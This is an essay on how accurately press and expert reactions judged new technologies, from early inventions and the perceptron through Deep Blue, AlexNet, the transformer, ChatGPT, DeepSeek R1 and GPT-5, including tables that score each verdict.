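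The economic historian Joel Mokyr, replying to Rosenberg, disputes that people lacked imagination. In the 1950s many people imagined that space travel would be common by the end of the century, but few foresaw cheap, decentralised communication. Mokyr compares inventions to mutations, most of which disappear, and notes that 70% of new products that reach supermarket shelves are gone within a year. Expecting more from every invention would correct the errors in Rosenberg's list but introduce many new ones.

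### The forty-year wait for electricity

An invention's consequences are even harder to judge when they are slow to appear. Dynamos began supplying electricity commercially in the early 1880s, but American factories did not show large productivity gains from it until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David examined this lag in a 1990 article comparing the dynamo with the computer, and Rosenberg builds on that article.

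A factory owner gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and changing nothing else. Steam power reached the machines through shafts and belts, which determined where the machines had to stand. Electric motors let owners arrange machines to suit the work, but owners had to redesign their factories to benefit, and learning how took decades of experiment. Many owners also saw no reason to scrap buildings that would last for years more. David found that the early adopters were mostly new industries building their first plants, such as makers of tobacco products and electrical machinery. The share of American factories using electric power rose from a quarter in 1910 to three-quarters in 1930.

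An observer in 1900 who judged electricity overrated because it had not yet raised productivity would have been wrong. But people can also use such a delay to excuse a technology that will never succeed, because the two cases can look much the same for the first twenty years. Smaller early successes can help to distinguish them. Electricity almost immediately created a new industry, the production of aluminium and other materials by electrolysis, long before it transformed the ordinary factory.

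### What a collection of cases leaves out

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that he deliberately chose some of the century's most important innovations. Like any list of famous blunders, his list gives no count of the inventions that people rightly ignored. Retellings also introduce errors. Van Hare dates the sceptical Scientific American article to January 1905, nine months before the flights it discusses, while the Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wright Brothers Bibliography* gives the correct year, 1906. Rosenberg writes that Bell Labs revealed the transistor to the public in December 1947, when only people inside the company had seen it.

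AI Impacts' survey of abrupt advances, which Grace summarises, is more systematic. It covers nearly 40 trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of buildings. On average, 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps of more than a century's progress. The researchers chose trends they suspected contained jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. If all an observer knows is that someone has broken a record, a jump of that size is therefore unlikely.

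The survey did not collect contemporary verdicts, so it cannot measure anyone's precision or recall. It does provide evidence on how jumps in capability relate to their consequences, and Grace's impression is that the connection is loose. Penicillin caused no abrupt change in American syphilis deaths, which fell fastest slightly before it was widely used. It was far less unpleasant than the previous treatment, but not clearly more effective in those who took it. American cotton production was growing as fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 as after it.

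Some of the largest jumps had little practical effect. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Jumps were most common in features that were not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for the other trends.

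A jump can also reflect years of steady progress that suddenly becomes useful. The Wrights' 1903 machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. By 1919, aeroplanes had improved enough for one to cross the Atlantic without stopping, about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Records of Atlantic crossings would not have shown this progress beforehand, but someone who tracked the range and speed of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming.

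Jumps seem to signal more progress to come. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The size of a jump can also depend on how the researchers extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing along a straight line or an exponential curve, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was speeding up towards a limit, as the naval figures suggest.

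## How AI systems from the perceptron to AlphaFold were received

The nine AI systems below appeared between 1958 and 2020, long enough ago for much of their effect to be visible. Like the earlier inventions, they are famous cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often judgments made at release are wrong.

### The perceptron, 1958

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples, to reporters in Washington. Its output unit multiplied each incoming signal *v* by an adjustable weight *w*, and switched on if the total reached a threshold *θ*:

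*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ ≥ *θ*.

Training changed the perceptron's weights when it made mistakes. Rosenblatt had not built the machine yet, so he simulated it on an IBM computer. That computer weighed nine tonnes and was less powerful than a modern television remote control, according to The Economist's *The future. Humans will add to AI's limitations* (2020). The simulated perceptron correctly classified a square as being on the left or right of its field of view in 97 of 100 trials.

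The *New York Times* reported that the navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". *The New Yorker* called it the first serious rival to the human brain. Rosenblatt later complained about the headlines, but he had encouraged some of the excitement. He told the *Times* that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that translating speech was only one more difficult step away.

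The demonstration was less impressive than it sounded. The perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles scattered at random. A single unit of this kind cannot even detect that exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit fires when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to at least a threshold, *θ*. It must not fire when both inputs are off and the total is zero, so *θ* must be positive. It must fire when either input is on alone, so each weight must be at least *θ*. The two weights together then exceed *θ*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

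The AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued with Rosenblatt at conferences and in 1969 published a book with Seymour Papert on the limits of perceptrons. Other specialists had already lost interest by 1963, when the main collection of early AI papers left out neural networks because its editors found the progress "barely discernible".

Networks with several layers of adjustable weights do not have the limit, but in the 1960s nobody had a good way to train them. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes how neural networks learned to read handwritten ZIP codes in the late 1980s, but advanced further only once graphics chips and data from the internet became available. Software that recognises faces and translates speech now uses neural networks distantly descended from the perceptron.

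### Deep Blue, 1997

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on May 11, 1997. *Newsweek* had called the match "The Brain's Last Stand" on its cover. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report that IBM accredited more than 300 journalists, and that some articles compared the blow to mankind's self-image with those dealt by Galileo and Darwin. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the press had exaggerated the story's importance, because chess was much easier than the practical problems AI researchers were trying to solve.

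Kasparov was well placed to judge Deep Blue's chess, but he overrated the computer science behind it. He wrote that one of its moves might mark a revolution in the field and earn its makers a Nobel Prize. IBM retired Deep Blue after its match with him, and AI later advanced mainly through other methods.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott gave a much better verdict within three days. In McDermott (1997), *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, a longer version of a *New York Times* article of May 14, he calls the machine "a little bit" intelligent because it knew a great deal about one very narrow subject. He expected steady small improvements in AI rather than big breakthroughs. Yet a year earlier he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Although he was right about Deep Blue, he misjudged neural networks, which later transformed AI. He gave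 them as an example of press hype, a supposed revolution that had turned into one useful tool among several.

Much of the public argument was about whether Deep Blue could think. Writing in the online magazine *Slate* a week after the match, Saletan (1997) sorted the reactions into 20 types, most of which concerned intelligence, Kasparov's nerves or IBM's motives. People were consoling themselves that the mathematician John von Neumann had called chess a mere "computation", but one *Los Angeles Times* reporter looked ahead and pointed out that von Neumann had said the same of law and economics.

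Some specialists responded to Deep Blue by lowering their opinion of chess. After it first won a game against Kasparov, in February 1996, The Spokesman-Review quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called the win "a watershed event" but said he now realised chess did not require thought.

IBM benefited from the match, whatever its scientific value. Saletan reports that IBM spent about $5 million on the machine and the event, and that marketing analysts valued the publicity at about $150 million. McCarthy (1997), the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, suspects that big companies found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research.

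### Watson, 2011

IBM's next public contest was the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of puns and allusions. IBM's system, Watson, searched a large store of text, scored many possible answers and pressed the buzzer when the best score was high enough. In February 2011 it finished with $77,147, while the two best human players had $24,000 and $21,600.

When IBM's Watson won on *Jeopardy!*, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!': Trivial, It's Not". It described the win as proof, for IBM, of a big step towards machines that understand people and perhaps replace some of them. IBM announced a medical version the same week and expected the first products within two years. The philosopher John Searle objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that Watson had not understood the questions and did not know it had won.

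The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project that never came into clinical use. In 2018 the health news site STAT, citing internal IBM documents, reported that specialists had found some of Watson's treatment recommendations unsafe. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its medical business. Recommending a cancer treatment differs from answering a quiz clue, which has one agreed answer, because a patient's records are often incomplete and doctors may disagree about the best treatment.

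### AlexNet, 2012

AlexNet was a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. In the autumn of 2012 it won ImageNet, an annual contest between programs that label photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winners in 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. AlexNet's improvement on the 2011 winner was equal to more than four years of progress at the earlier rate, although that rate is based on only two contests. This was a small jump compared with the largest ones recorded by AI Impacts, which exceed a century of progress.

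Less than two months after the contest, the *New York Times* put deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, on its front page. It quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the technique, as saying that jumps in accuracy of this kind were "very rare indeed". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *The New Yorker* two days later that Hinton had built a better ladder, but one that would not necessarily reach the moon. Several technology companies sided with LeCun and bid for the three researchers' new firm that December, and Google bought it in March 2013. Deep learning soon dominated image recognition, then speech recognition and translation.

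### AlphaGo, 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a system from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. *Wired* wrote that the match had "redefined the future", and within days the South Korean government announced an AI research fund worth about $860 million.

LeCun, by then head of AI research at Facebook, was more cautious. He wrote during the match that humans and animals do most of their learning from raw data, without labels or rewards, and that researchers still did not know how to make machines learn this way. He compared such learning to a cake, on which reinforcement learning, the method AlphaGo used, was only the cherry. Most of the next decade's progress did come from systems trained on raw text. But developers later used reinforcement learning to improve those systems at mathematics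 and programming, so his comparison probably understated its importance.

### The transformer, 2017, and GPT-2, 2019

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in a paper in June 2017. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer relates each word directly to all the others, so computers can process the words together and train much larger networks. The paper reported a clear improvement in translation from English to German. The press hardly noticed. The technology site TechCrunch covered it that August as an advance in translation.

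"Attention Is All You Need" described plans to apply the transformer to images, audio and video. Those applications later succeeded, but the plans were far from a prediction of today's language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that he saw the transformer's importance the day after the paper appeared. He was speaking years later, but OpenAI did publish its first transformer language model within a year of the paper.

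Its successor, GPT-2, received much more attention in February 2019, largely because OpenAI withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. *The Guardian* reported that the text generator might be "too dangerous to release". Three days later Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published a critique titled "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

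### GPT-3, from May to December 2020

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on May 28, 2020. The model had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The main novelty was that GPT-3 could attempt an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

Within days, nostalgebraist (2020), a machine-learning practitioner and enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called the GPT-3 paper "a disappointing paper". The writer argued that GPT-2 had been the real advance, because it showed how much a bigger transformer could do, and that GPT-3 showed the same thing at a larger scale. One graph in the paper showed almost no benefit from giving the model more than one example. The writer also singled out a result that OpenAI had treated as minor. Given a definition of an invented word such as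 "farduddle", GPT-3 used the word properly in a sentence six times out of six.

One reader replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that larger models would become more capable, and that GPT-3 had confirmed it. The reader and the person they were answering largely agreed about the facts. GPT-3 was no great jump in capability if it was the next point on an existing trend. But a reviewer who looks only for departures from the trend will miss that a trend that continues through a hundredfold increase in model size is important news, because developers can expect to gain from another increase.

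In the comments below the review, nostalgebraist made a more testable forecast, that people would always prefer to train a model further on their own data. For most purposes, people now type instructions to a general model instead, although developers train those models further to follow instructions.

The Economist's survey *Artificial intelligence and its limits* (2020) appeared on June 11, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper and on the same day OpenAI announced that it would let outside developers use its language models. In the opening article, *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, Tim Cross wrote that "an autumnal breeze" was picking up after years of hype. He reported that managers were finding AI hard to use and that an analyst at Gartner thought 2020 might be the year AI started down the hype cycle. The article does not mention GPT-3, and Cross probably finished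 it before many people outside OpenAI had tried the model.

Cross was right that another collapse in research funding was unlikely, and that AI had not replaced radiologists, although Hinton had suggested in 2016 that it soon would. But he thought self-driving cars might never arrive, and in October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. He also wrote that language systems had only a "shallow appearance of understanding", which would limit their usefulness, and he expected such limits to be fundamental unless there was another breakthrough. Over the next few years, developers greatly reduced those limits by enlarging and refining the same kind of model.

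Enthusiasm for GPT-3 grew quickly in July 2020, when more people got access. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* quotes a developer who said that playing with the model felt "like seeing the future". Another developer had used it to design web pages from descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon". The magazine called GPT-3 a huge leap forward but said it would not bring anyone closer to true intelligence. Doubters also had plenty of evidence. For example, Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) reports that in one tester's trial, GPT-3 wrongly rated a pencil as heavier than a toaster.

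Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on July 19 that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much". People often quote only those words, but he also said that AI would change the world and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse". He was playing down the product while making a very large claim about the technology. Many researchers also wanted to restrain expectations, including deliprao, who admits this in *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype*.

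Marginal Revolution's *The case against the import of GPT-3* (2020) reproduces an email from Agustin Lebron, who called the model a towering achievement but "clearly a dead-end" on the way to human-level AI. He wrote that the people most excited about GPT-3 tended to have the least experience of building such systems, and that his friends in machine learning largely agreed it was a dead end. Part of his evidence was that the transformer was already three years old and nobody had improved on it. But the leading language models of the following years were also transformers, so the architecture's age was a poor reason to expect progress to stop.

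Few of the skeptics could test GPT-3 themselves. Synced (2020) reported in August that Marcus, by then a prominent critic of language models, had repeatedly asked for access and not received it.

A small group drew the opposite conclusion from the same paper. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay begun in May 2020 and revised since, the independent writer Gwern argues that neural networks become more intelligent mainly by growing larger and learning from more data, and that GPT-3 was strong evidence for this. Gwern had expected the gains to be shrinking by GPT-3's size and changed position when they were not. But Gwern thought that few organisations would change their research plans, let alone start an arms race. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that Google's laboratories were giving priority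 to scale.

The same retrospective describes disappointment as the consensus in May 2020, but this is an advocate's account of the opposition. People on a forum with many readers sympathetic to scaling argued about the paper from the start. Opinion changed quickly, and in December the paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS.

### AlphaFold 2, 2020

Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and finding one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. On November 30, 2020, its organisers announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. They regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

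*Nature*'s headline that day began "It will change everything", quoting Andrei Lupas, a biologist who had helped judge the contest. Two days later the structural biologist Stephen Curry objected that DeepMind had not solved protein folding. AlphaFold predicted a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein reaches it, and its errors were still too large for some work on drugs. Both points were fair, but neither meant the system would be of little use. DeepMind released the code in July 2021, and about a year later it published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Lupas had also expected AlphaFold to change medicine, which is harder to judge because new drugs usually take ten years or more to develop.

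### Scoring the verdicts

The table marks each verdict as a hit, a false alarm, a miss or a correct dismissal.

| System | Capability jump | Consequence so far | Press verdict | Expert verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Small | Little for decades, then very large | *New York Times*, July 1958: false alarm (debatable) | Editors of the AI collection, 1963: miss (debatable) |
| Deep Blue | Beat the champion after decades of steady progress | Small outside chess | *Newsweek*, May 1997: false alarm | McDermott, May 1997: correct dismissal |
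| Watson | Large, at quiz questions | Small | *New York Times*, February 2011: false alarm | Searle, February 2011: correct dismissal (debatable) |
| AlexNet | About four years' progress in one | Very large | *New York Times*, November 2012: hit | LeCun, November 2012: hit; Marcus, November 2012: miss (debatable) |
| AlphaGo | Large | Moderate, mostly through later systems | *Wired*, March 2016: hit (debatable) | LeCun, March 2016: correct dismissal (debatable) |
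| Transformer | Moderate, in translation | Very large | TechCrunch, August 2017: miss | Its inventors, June 2017: hit (debatable) |
| GPT-2 | Moderate | Large, through its successors | *The Guardian*, February 2019: hit (debatable) | Lipton, February 2019: miss |
| GPT-3 | On trend, but a very large step | Very large | *The Economist*, June 2020: miss (debatable) | nostalgebraist, May 2020: miss; Gwern, 2020: hit |
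| AlphaFold 2 | Very large | Large in biology, open in medicine | *Nature*, November 2020: hit | Lupas, November 2020: hit |

Whether early judgments of the perceptron look right depends on when they are assessed. In 1975 the editors of the 1963 collection seemed to have judged it well, and the newspapers badly. The newspapers' forecasts of machines that talk and recognise faces have since come true, though more than half a century late and with networks far more complex than Rosenblatt's. An investor in 1958 would still have lost money, so "false alarm" seems the better verdict for anyone who had to act on the news.

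Several other marks are debatable because the writer was answering a different question. Searle was discussing understanding, and a machine that understood nothing could still have transformed medicine. *The Guardian* was reporting OpenAI's fear of misuse, which proved exaggerated for GPT-2, and its story conveyed the model's importance largely incidentally. *The Economist* was judging AI as a whole, when the best new evidence was two weeks old. Marcus said only that deep learning might not lead to human-level intelligence, so his remark is a miss only if readers took it as advice to ignore the technique.

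AlphaGo is the hardest case to judge. Hardly anyone uses a Go program at work, so its importance depends mostly on its influence on later research. *Wired* was right if DeepMind's later scientific systems and the revival of reinforcement learning count as effects of AlphaGo, but some of that research would have happened anyway.

The experts judged Deep Blue more accurately than the newspapers did, but GPT-2 less accurately. McDermott, Lipton and nostalgebraist were all right that the systems they discussed used familiar methods. This was a good reason to expect little from Deep Blue, because its methods suited only chess and similar games. The GPT models' method worked on almost any text and was still improving with size, so its familiarity was a poor reason to expect little from them.

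### Press coverage of AI as a whole

Larger samples give better evidence of what reporters normally write. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI. They paid three people to rate each paragraph for optimism or pessimism and to mark specific hopes and fears, such as better healthcare or loss of control.

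Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage fell after 1987, when enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed. It reached its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI was more than three times larger in recent years than in the 1980s. Worry that the field was making too little progress was more common in the past. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a separate analysis that also found no evidence that news coverage of AI is negative.

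If reporters are hopeful in good years and bad, as this steady optimism suggests, a favourable article is weak evidence that the system it describes matters. However, the study measured the articles' tone but not their accuracy, and raters agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic.

British news coverage of AI depended heavily on companies. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that 33% of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Reporters who rely on companies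 for news will hear about a product launch or a televised match, but they can easily miss a technical paper, even one from Google, such as the transformer paper.

### Contests and methods

Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo all played famous people in public and received enormous coverage. Fast and Horvitz found that chess was among the keywords most closely tied to AI in the *New York Times* of the late 1990s. Few people outside the field at first noticed the transformer or the GPT-3 paper, neither of which involved a human opponent. This suggests that the press overrates victories over people and underrates methods that other researchers can build on.

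AlexNet, AlphaFold 2 and the perceptron all drew press coverage without beating a human champion. AlexNet competed against other programs in a contest that interested mainly specialists, but its method was on a newspaper's front page within two months. Interest in AI at that newspaper had already been rising for three years, so AlexNet did not start it. AlphaFold 2 received immediate worldwide coverage and proved very useful to other scientists. Reporters were also enthusiastic about the perceptron.

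The heavily covered systems all had a story that a newspaper could tell in a sentence and an organisation that wanted it told. The story was that a machine had beaten a champion, solved a fifty-year-old problem in biology or become too dangerous to release. A better way to translate German doesn't make that kind of story. How easily a result can be explained has little to do with how much it matters, which would explain why the coverage was wrong about Watson but right about AlphaFold 2.

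Whether other researchers adopted a system's design was a better clue, although it took longer to appear. Most of the leading entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest used networks like AlexNet. Within 16 months of the transformer paper, both OpenAI and Google had built general language models on the design. Deep Blue's special-purpose chess chips were not adopted as widely.

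## How AI releases since ChatGPT were received

The leading laboratories already had something like ChatGPT's design, so researchers could not adopt it as they had adopted AlexNet's. But ChatGPT reached far more people than any earlier chatbot, which a judgment based on technical novelty would miss.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on an improved version of GPT-3, on November 30, 2022. In a few short posts announcing it, Altman called it an early demo and "very much a research release", though he also thought that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

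OpenAI's staff expected little of ChatGPT. That autumn the company had decided to shelve the chatbot and work on more specialised tools, and it changed its mind only when those failed to catch on internally. Its president, Greg Brockman, later told *Forbes* that nobody there had thought ChatGPT was really useful. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

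These people knew the technology as well as anyone, and their familiarity with it may have been part of the problem. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI said afterwards that staff worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. Outside developers had been able to use the underlying model for about ten months, and Altman had expected one of them to build a popular chatbot. But OpenAI's rules had long forbidden many of the most interesting chatbots, so the lack of a popular one doesn't show that developers missed the opportunity.

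In January 2023 LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an online meeting that ChatGPT was "nothing revolutionary" but "well put together". Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* reported this under a headline saying that experts did not think ChatGPT was groundbreaking. NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary,'* specifies that LeCun was talking about "underlying techniques". His reason was that many companies and laboratories had built similar systems.

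Meta's AI chief was right that ChatGPT's techniques were not particularly innovative. The transformer was five years old, and earlier in 2022 OpenAI had published the main training method, in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'*, reports that AI researchers generally agreed with him. The people who thought ChatGPT would be hugely consequential were also right. By November 2025 it had about 800 million users, and its success had pushed Google, Meta and Microsoft into building competing products. A small jump in capability had very large consequences, as Verhoeven and colleagues would expect of a minor modification that finally makes an invention usable.

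LeCun's other remarks were closer to forecasts. He compared ChatGPT with Watson, which had never become the everyday tool the public imagined. That comparison proved wrong, because ChatGPT did come into everyday use. He also said OpenAI would soon face competitors with much the same technology. It did, although its best model kept a lead for about a year.

Carpenter called LeCun's view "only half the story", because the public cared about ease of use and a minimum level of reliability. Meta had released two language models in 2022. BlenderBot 3 was sometimes incoherent or offensive, and Meta withdrew Galactica's public demo after three days. Similar technology met opposite receptions within months, but the comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT's extra training made it better behaved as well as more pleasant to use.

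User numbers from ChatGPT's first five days were a better guide to its importance than the judgments of its makers or expert critics. But those users could have been just curious, and nobody could yet tell how many would come back.

### GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Eight days later, 14 researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, posted a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

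The Microsoft researchers worried that GPT-4 might have memorised the answers to standard tests, so they made up unusual tasks. They asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for technical diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They admitted that their approach was subjective and informal.

Marcus replied within days that OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a clever answer was new or copied. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *New York Times* that big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. The Microsoft team had also tested an early version of GPT-4 that the public never got, so other researchers could not repeat the experiments exactly.

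These objections to the evidence were sound, but the enthusiasts were right that GPT-4 was a major advance. Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, an August 2025 review of its successor, remembers GPT-4 as the model that passed a bar exam and became a useful programming assistant. The *Sparks* paper was also careful to report weaknesses, including that GPT-4 was bad at problems that require planning ahead because it composed its answers one word at a time. From 2024, developers greatly reduced this weakness by training models to work through a problem before answering.

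The claim in the title is harder to score. People who think today's systems descend from GPT-4 and are close to AGI will call it a hit, while those who think AGI will need different methods will call it a false alarm. The paper gave no date or result that would settle the matter, and saying that a system shows "sparks" of AGI is a weak claim.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1. R1 was free to use, and anyone could download it. Six days later the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and many people concluded that China had caught up. Nvidia's shares fell sharply the next day.

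Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular blog on AI, disagrees. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (August 2025), he calls R1 an ordinary good model, "substantially behind the frontier". Later events mostly support this. According to Willison (2026), *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the "best" model changed five times in November 2025, always among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A year later, every model Willison puts in the top class is again American.

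The judgment that Chinese models would matter has held up better. In a May 2026 talk, Willison called one downloadable Chinese model "very effective" and described another that ran on a laptop and beat an expensive American model at his favourite drawing test. R1 also influenced American companies. Within two weeks of its release, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and OpenAI released one in August 2025. R1 was therefore good evidence that good models would be widely available, although it was wrongly taken to show that China had drawn level.

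Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik may have been a forecast of how Americans would react to R1 rather than a judgment of R1 itself. The first Sputnik did little except orbit and send out radio beeps. It was important mainly because of the American response, which included founding NASA and spending much more on science teaching.

### GPT-5, August 2025

The public had been waiting for GPT-5 for more than two years when OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025. Field (2025) reports in *GPT-5 failed the hype test* that Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*, the night before the release. Altman also told reporters that chatting with GPT-5 was like talking to "a PhD-level expert".

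Users soon found that GPT-5 kept counting three b's in "blueberry" and labelled a map of the United States with made-up names such as "New Jefst" and "Krizona". People who preferred the friendlier manner of an older model, GPT-4o, complained until OpenAI brought it back. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

Opinion of GPT-5 softened within about a week. Field reports that people generally saw it as a smaller advance than they had expected, but faster, cheaper and less prone to making up facts. One version led a popular coding ranking.

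In one of the best early reviews of GPT-5, Wildeford judged it an incremental step that matched existing trends and was disappointing only to people with unrealistic expectations. Wildeford also pointed out that about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Many of them had never used the stronger models that experts were comparing GPT-5 with, so they saw a much larger improvement.

### Why one release looked too good and the other too bad

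Mowshowitz thinks the forces that made people overrate R1 worked in reverse on GPT-5, making people underrate it. The table shows his list for each model side by side.

| Factor | R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Reports of a "six million dollar model" made it seem astonishingly cheap | People assumed it had cost far more than it did |
| Product | A clean app that showed the model's reasoning went viral | Usage limits, missing features and a faulty router, the software that chooses which version answers, spoiled the first days |
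| Style | Its unfamiliar style made it seem better than it was | Its unfamiliar style made it seem worse, and many people judged it without trying the version that reasons |
| Timing | It came out at an ideal moment | It followed an Anthropic release, and earlier models had already delivered much of the progress since GPT-4 |
| Type of model | People made no allowance for its being a quick imitation with little safety testing | People gave it little credit for being a more efficient refinement |
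| Momentum | Stories that China was gaining | Stories that OpenAI was slowing down |
| Interested groups | Believers in open models spread the excitement | The same people, and those who thought OpenAI was failing, spread the gloom |
| Stock market | It overreacted | It shrugged |
| Name | No counterpart | "GPT-5" promised another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 |

The cost figure came from DeepSeek's technical paper on V3, the model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek gave about $5.6 million as the cost of renting chips for the final training run, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. Comparing these sums with the entire budgets of American laboratories was a mistake. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for GPT-5, so comparing its cost with DeepSeek's relies on inference. Wildeford guessed from GPT-5's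 speed that it was smaller than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February.

The effects of timing and of the name are easier to check. Reviewers saw a modest gain if they compared GPT-5 with o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from earlier in 2025, and an enormous one if they compared it with GPT-4. Peter Gostev, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went back to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. Wildeford thinks o1 should have been called GPT-5, and another commentator would have given o3 that name. If OpenAI had done either, the model released in August 2025 would probably have been seen as a routine update, even with the same abilities.

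R1's app led people to overestimate the model's ability, but it also introduced many of them to reasoning models, and ChatGPT had already shown how much an easy interface can matter. A smooth launch is therefore reasonable evidence that people will use a product, but poor evidence that the model is much more capable than earlier ones. Even the link between a smooth launch and use is loose. Mowshowitz reports that use of OpenAI's models rose after GPT-5's troubled launch.

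Mowshowitz drew up the lists after deciding that R1 was overrated and GPT-5 underrated. The lists don't weight their nine factors, so a writer could pick among them to explain almost any reception, much as Gartner's exceptions can fit almost any technology. He also has positions to defend, since he thinks AGI is probably coming and wants to keep American limits on chip exports to China, and he worried that disappointment with GPT-5 would mislead US policymakers. A better test would be to rate these factors for each new release in its first week, predict which way they will push opinion, and check the predictions a year later.

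### The critics' claims about GPT-5 a year later

The *Financial Times* asked that August whether AI was "hitting a wall". Marcus gave the most sweeping answer, calling GPT-5 the "central icon of the entire scaling approach to get to AGI" and saying that it "didn't work". The reasoning was that AI companies had raised vast sums by promising that larger models would keep getting more intelligent, and GPT-5 was supposed to prove this. If years of work and money had produced only a modest gain, more of the same was unlikely to lead to AGI.

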